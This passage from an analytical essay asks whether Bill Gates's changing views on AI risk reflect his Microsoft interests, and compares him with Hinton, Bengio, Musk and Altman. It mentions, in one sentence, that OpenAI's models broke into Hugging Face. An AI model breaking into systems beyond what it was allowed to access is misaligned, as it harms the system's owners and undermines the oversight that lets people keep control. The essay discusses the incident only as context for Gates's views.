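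Gates can also point out that he kept naming AI's risks. In early 2024 he said he would ask a time traveller from 2100 whether AI had doomed or helped humanity, according to Fortune (2024). BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* quotes his post on *The Coming Wave*, a book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. In the post, Gates listed loss of control among the main dangers and said that readers of Suleyman's remedies might wonder whether people could "really accomplish all this in time". In January 2026 he called bioterrorism with open-source AI a greater risk than a natural pandemic, Pringle reported.

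This disproves the cruder accusation that he ignored or hid the dangers. It doesn't show that he weighed them impartially, because a Microsoft shareholder loses little by naming a risk unless the remedy would hurt Microsoft. Restrictions on open-source AI, for example, might hurt OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed. Support for binding limits on those models would have been better evidence of his independence.

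Gates defended his opposition to a pause on practical grounds when he spoke to Reuters in April 2023. He said, "I don't really understand who they're saying could stop," and questioned whether every country would agree to stop. Rigby (2023) also quotes him as adding "and why to stop". The first two objections are about enforcement, but the last suggests that he saw no strong reason for a pause even if it could work, so the practical defence explains only part of his position.

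Finally, Gates promised in July 2022 to give his fortune to charity. This was before the biology exam and ChatGPT, so he was not responding to criticism of his views on AI. The promise is evidence against greed as a motive, but not against loyalty to the company he founded or pride in its success. In August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates said that the profit incentives of running a company no longer drove him, but conceded that his wealth and his history at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger.

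### How much can optimism prove?

Optimism alone is poor evidence of bias, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose speakers swayed by their interests sound optimistic about AI 90% of the time, and other speakers 60% of the time. Hearing optimism then raises the odds of bias by a factor of 1.5 (90 divided by 60). A listener who began with even odds (50%) should now put the chance of bias at 60%. The increase is small because plenty of people with nothing to gain are optimistic too.

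A warning is stronger evidence. On the same numbers, a swayed speaker gives a warning 10% of the time and an unswayed speaker 40% of the time, so a warning cuts the odds that the speaker is swayed to a quarter of what they were.

The table adds two cases, also with invented numbers. In one, the speaker has just seen an impressive demonstration, which makes an unswayed speaker more likely to be optimistic. In the other, he stays calm about loss of control after AI improves much faster than he expected.

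| What the listener hears | Chance if swayed | Chance if unswayed | Effect on the odds | Chance he was swayed, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | 60% |
| Optimism after an impressive demonstration | 90% | 75% | × 1.2 | About 55% |
| Calm about control after a surprising advance | 60% | 30% | × 2 | About 67% |
| A warning | 10% | 40% | ÷ 4 | 20% |

The results depend on the numbers chosen. A critic who thinks almost no unbiased person would have been calm about controlling AI in 2023 should draw a much stronger conclusion from the third row.

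Repeated optimistic interviews add less evidence of bias than they seem to, because they come from one man with one set of beliefs. Someone who was honestly optimistic in February 2023 would probably have been so in March as well. If ten such interviews were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds of bias by 1.5, and together they would multiply them by about 58, making bias look nearly certain.

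## Whether Gates's 2026 warning and other leaders' records support the charge

If Gates's interests drove his opinions about AI, his opinions should have changed when his interests did. His 2026 warning seems to contradict that explanation, because he asked governments to tax and restrict what Microsoft sells while he probably still owned a great deal of Microsoft stock. Some commentators nonetheless saw self-interest in the warning. Many others ignored his motives and argued about his forecasts and remedies.

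### What commentators said about his motives

Gizmodo gave Gates credit for an essay that "doesn't read like a sales pitch". It contrasted him with Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, saying that their long essays always conclude that their own companies are the ones to make AI safe. Gates wrote that AI companies should not lead the planning, and that elected officials, teachers and health workers should take part. He praised Anthropic's Claude Code but didn't recommend that anyone buy it. Microsoft had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

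AV Club mocked Gates mainly for being late, since people without fortunes had been giving the same warnings for years. It still credited him with "pretty decent ideas".

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, raised the most specific suspicion in *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026). In a quick list of replies, she wrote that Gates's assurance that AI's errors will be fixed "plays well with trying to prop up genAI valuations". She made a similar point about his claim that this technology differs from all earlier ones, which AI companies also make to investors.

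Bryson's argument shows how a warning can serve the same interests as a boast. Someone who says that AI will soon make almost no mistakes and replace most office workers also implies that AI companies will be extremely valuable. But Bryson described the effect of Gates's words and offered no evidence that he intended it. Gates also wanted to tax AI, which investors would be unlikely to welcome.

Other writers suspected that he wanted influence more than money. The Verge's *Bill Gates is deeply worried about AI* described the essay as an attempt to "reclaim a central role" in shaping AI. *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), from the sceptical podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, looked for the "core motivations" behind essays by Gates, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Treating the three together can hide how much they disagree. Zuckerberg wanted as many people as possible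 to have AI, whereas Gates's December letter proposed restricting how companies release some powerful models.

*In Defence of Bill Gates* (Klein, 2026) defended Gates's motives in response to that letter. Stephen Klein, who publishes a newsletter and promotes his own AI product, accepted that sceptics had a fair case, because Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest backers and rich people can buy a louder voice. But he concluded that Gates is "not someone positioning himself for gain", because Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, the foundation's trust has sold its Microsoft shares, and Gates has pledged nearly all his wealth to charity.

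The pledge is good evidence against greed, but the share sale is not, because by then the shares belonged to the Trust and no longer to Gates. Klein did not mention the shares Gates may still own himself, or Gates's work advising Microsoft after he left the board. Klein's objection to "answering arguments by attacking motives" is more persuasive. He wrote that if people dismiss every warning from the rich as self-interest and every warning from industry as positioning, nobody is left to raise the alarm.

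### What they said about his forecasts and remedies

Most prominent responses were about jobs and taxes, with little on loss of control, the danger that most worries AI-safety writers. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning four days after the essay appeared and urged Congress to stand up to "Big Tech oligarchs", according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says Bill Gates Is Right About AI Posing 'Grave Threat'* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, said he loved Gates "but I don't see what he sees", and expected AI to create jobs on an unprecedented scale.

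The evidence on jobs was mixed. Bank of America's economists had found little sign of a broad jobs crisis, Benzinga reported, while Goldman Sachs had found that job openings since 2022 had generally grown more slowly in industries more exposed to AI. Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, sided with Huang, arguing that rising productivity has always changed the kinds of work people do without causing lasting mass unemployment. History can't settle the dispute, because Gates argues that AI, unlike any earlier machine, can also do the new work.

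Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Gates had "the diagnosis right but the prescription mostly wrong". He cited Stanford research on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

Etzioni would accept a robot tax, because American tax rules favour buying a machine over hiring a person, but he rejected a tax on tokens. A class using an AI tutor might consume tokens all day, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use few, so the tax would fall on the wrong users. He added that companies could avoid it by running AI on their own devices or on foreign servers. He also noted that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen 280-fold in two years, which would shrink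 the revenue. (A fixed charge per token would avoid that last problem.)

Bryson agreed with Gates about crime, autonomous weapons and children, but wanted to tax the people who profit from AI because robots are hard to count. Klein objected to the single AI office in the December letter. He argued that an office that answers to the president and relies on data from AI companies would not be independent. He preferred a body of experts with no financial stake, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

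Some of these critics had interests in AI too. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on. Etzioni, who opposes reserving care work for people, disclosed that he sits on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for the elderly. That board seat doesn't make his point about call centres wrong, just as owning shares doesn't make Gates's arguments wrong.

### Is the reversal a clean test?

Gates's proposed token tax would raise the cost of using AI, and Microsoft makes money when its customers use more of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Microsoft is among the companies competing to help businesses adopt tools that could replace workers. If Gates's views simply followed Microsoft's commercial interest, he would not have proposed the tax.

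Still, Gates could have risked more with his warning. He avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name. The education researcher Stephen Downes called his support for a slowdown "just an offhand comment". By December Gates had also softened his request on tax. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reports that he urged lawmakers in a letter to consider changing tax laws to encourage employment over automation. The letter also backed restrictions that OpenAI's own leaders had recently proposed, so part of the industry already supported them.

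Gates went further than the industry in wanting legally binding rules. "No one thinks self-regulation is enough," he said on NBC's *Meet the Press* in September (quoted in McKay, 2026, *Bill Gates Suggests He's the Man to Convince Donald Trump to Regulate*). Government checks before release could delay Microsoft's products as well as OpenAI's.

It is hard to tell what prompted the reversal because several things changed within months. In January 2026 Gates still called his outlook "Optimism with Footnotes", the title of his annual letter, reprinted by Fortune (2026). By late August he thought harm was the more likely outcome. Between those dates he examined Claude Code, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the Trust also sold its last Microsoft shares, and the release of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's emails drew new attention to Gates's meetings with him.

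The share sale probably explains little, because the Trust did most of its selling in 2025, when Gates was still optimistic about AI. His own holding, if the press figures are right, was also far larger than what the Trust had left to sell.

Repairing his reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. Gates pulled out of an AI conference in February and answered a House committee's questions for six hours in June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He might therefore welcome a cause that many voters share. But publicity about AI brought more questions about Epstein, and CTV News expected the essay to draw "significant pushback" from Silicon Valley and the Trump administration. He could have chosen an easier subject if he wanted to restore his standing.

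These doubts make the warning weaker evidence against bias. In the earlier invented example, a warning cut the chance of bias from 50% to 20%, because biased speakers gave one only 10% of the time. If biased speakers have other reasons to warn and do so 25% of the time, the chance falls only to about 38%.

The warning is also better evidence about Gates in 2026 than about Gates in 2023, when critics have most reason to suspect him. Motivated reasoning usually leads people to demand more evidence before they accept an unwelcome conclusion, and rarely makes them immune to evidence. So a biased Gates might still have changed his mind, but later than he should have. The reversal is strong evidence against the idea that he would say whatever suited Microsoft, but it does little to rule out a bias that only delayed his change of mind.

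### The flawed messenger

Gates was referring to his wealth and his record at Microsoft when he conceded that he might be a flawed messenger. A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. Tech Brew reported that he also told Axios his past relationship with Epstein, which he called a "huge mistake", could affect how much weight his voice carries.

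Gates argued that he should be heard because he understands the technology, knows the industry from the inside, no longer has a company's profits to protect, and has worked on inequality for decades. He also thought a warning might carry more force from an "innovation lover" who is scared.

That last argument is sound but limited. People have reason to take notice when someone says something he would rather not believe, and Gates told GeekWire that it was "very unnatural" for him to think innovation might do more harm than good. His claim to have left the profit motive behind is weaker, because in 2025 he was still helping Microsoft's product groups compete.

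Gates's flaws matter to different parts of his message. His Microsoft shares are a reason to check what he says about regulating AI companies. His wealth may distort his view of care work, as Etzioni argued: Gates's father had carers because someone could pay them, and reserving such jobs for humans could leave poorer families with nobody. The Epstein affair may lead people to distrust Gates in general, but it doesn't affect whether AI can help someone build a bioweapon.

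Gates overstated how unusual his warning was. He told Semafor he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy, but Tech Brew remarked that Amodei might disagree. Two of the field's most famous researchers had also been warning about AI for more than three years.

### Hinton, Bengio, Musk and Altman

**Geoffrey Hinton**, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, worked part-time for Google from 2013. In March 2023, while still there, he told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had resigned. He said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He wrote that he had left so he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted "very responsibly". He was also 75 and ready to retire.

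Hinton is the clearest example of a company tie restraining what someone says. He told the newspaper that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. But he formed his fears while Google was still paying him, so his case is better evidence that interests influence what people say than that they influence what people believe.

**Yoshua Bengio**, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed the pause letter in March 2023. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, once thought decades or even centuries away, might be only years or decades away. He had co-founded a start-up, Element AI, but the software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020, and by 2023 he had no commercial stake comparable to Gates's.

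Bengio did take pride in his life's work, and he has since said that wanting to feel good about his research led him to look away from the dangers. That is motivated reasoning without a financial motive, and Gates could have been prone to it too. Bengio now has some professional interest in people taking the risks seriously, because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, but he was already worried in 2023.

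**Elon Musk** called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014. He co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he was an early signatory of the pause letter. Nevada records show that he incorporated a company called X.AI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He launched it publicly as xAI in July.

Musk's actions followed his business interests more closely than his statements did. A pause would have given his new company, xAI, time to catch up, so critics could reasonably doubt why he signed the call for one. But he had been voicing much the same fears for over eight years, so they did not originate with xAI. He said he would still prefer a pause but did not think one was realistic, and that he wanted to build a safer, truth-seeking AI instead. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would probably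 turn out well, and that even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

**Sam Altman** wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. In May 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive, he asked senators for an agency to license the most powerful models and told them he owned no shares in the company. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

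Then on 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) also reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

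Altman's change between 2023 and 2025 fits the charge of self-interest well, because he turned against approval rules as OpenAI came to have more to lose from them. The 2026 proposal is ambiguous evidence, because limits would restrict both OpenAI and its competitors, and a leading company loses less from a shared limit than one trying to catch up.

| | Direction of change | Direction of interest | Stated reason |
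|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | From concern (2015) to reassurance (2023) to alarm (2026) | Towards AI's success throughout; by 2026 perhaps also towards regaining public standing | Claude Code; the industry crossed its own danger thresholds |
| Hinton | From thinking the danger distant to public alarm (2023) | Towards protecting Google until he left | AI improved much faster than he expected |
| Bengio | From little concern to alarm (2023) | Pride in his field; no large commercial stake; later, a safety non-profit | ChatGPT shortened his timelines |
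| Musk | Still warned, but built a rival AI company (2023) | Towards slowing competitors, then towards xAI's success | A pause was unrealistic, so he would build safer AI |
| Altman | From alarm (2015) to opposing approval rules (2025) to proposing limits (2026) | Towards OpenAI's growth, and perhaps towards rules that bind competitors | Approval rules would cost America its lead; people must keep control |

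Hinton and Bengio are the most awkward comparison for Gates. Both changed their minds in early 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT and its successors could do. Gates had seen such a model months before the public did, yet in March 2023 he wrote that the control problem was no more urgent than before, and he took three more years to sound as worried as they did. He stood to gain far more money from AI's success than Bengio did, and unlike Hinton, who left Google, he kept his tie to Microsoft.

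But some people without a stake like his also stayed calm. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI threatens human existence. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the non-profit Santa Fe Institute, argued against them. Mitchell had no fortune at stake. Amodei is the opposite kind of exception, because he runs one of the largest AI companies and is among the most outspoken people about AI's dangers.

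### What five cases can prove

With only five people, coincidence can easily look like a pattern. If opinions had nothing to do with interests, and each person's change of opinion had an even chance of matching his interest, at least three of the five would match half the time and at least four about 19% of the time. Even four clear matches would therefore be weak evidence, and this group has fewer than four.

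The sample is also skewed, because these men are famous and most of them made news by changing their minds. They didn't change their minds independently, since they were all impressed by the same few models. Critics can also pick an interest to fit any opinion. If optimism raises share prices and alarm makes AI sound valuable, then whatever Gates says will appear to serve him, and his statements can't count for or against the charge.

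Public statements show what people are willing to say, which may not be what they believe. If Gates is right that other AI leaders are worried in private, readers can't tell from a leader's optimistic speeches whether he has fooled himself or is keeping quiet about his worries.

A fairer test would follow hundreds of researchers for years and confidentially ask them the same questions about AI risk before and after they joined or left AI companies. If those who joined became less worried than similar colleagues who stayed in universities, self-interest would be a likely cause. That result would still show only how people in such jobs tend to change, and Gates could be an exception.
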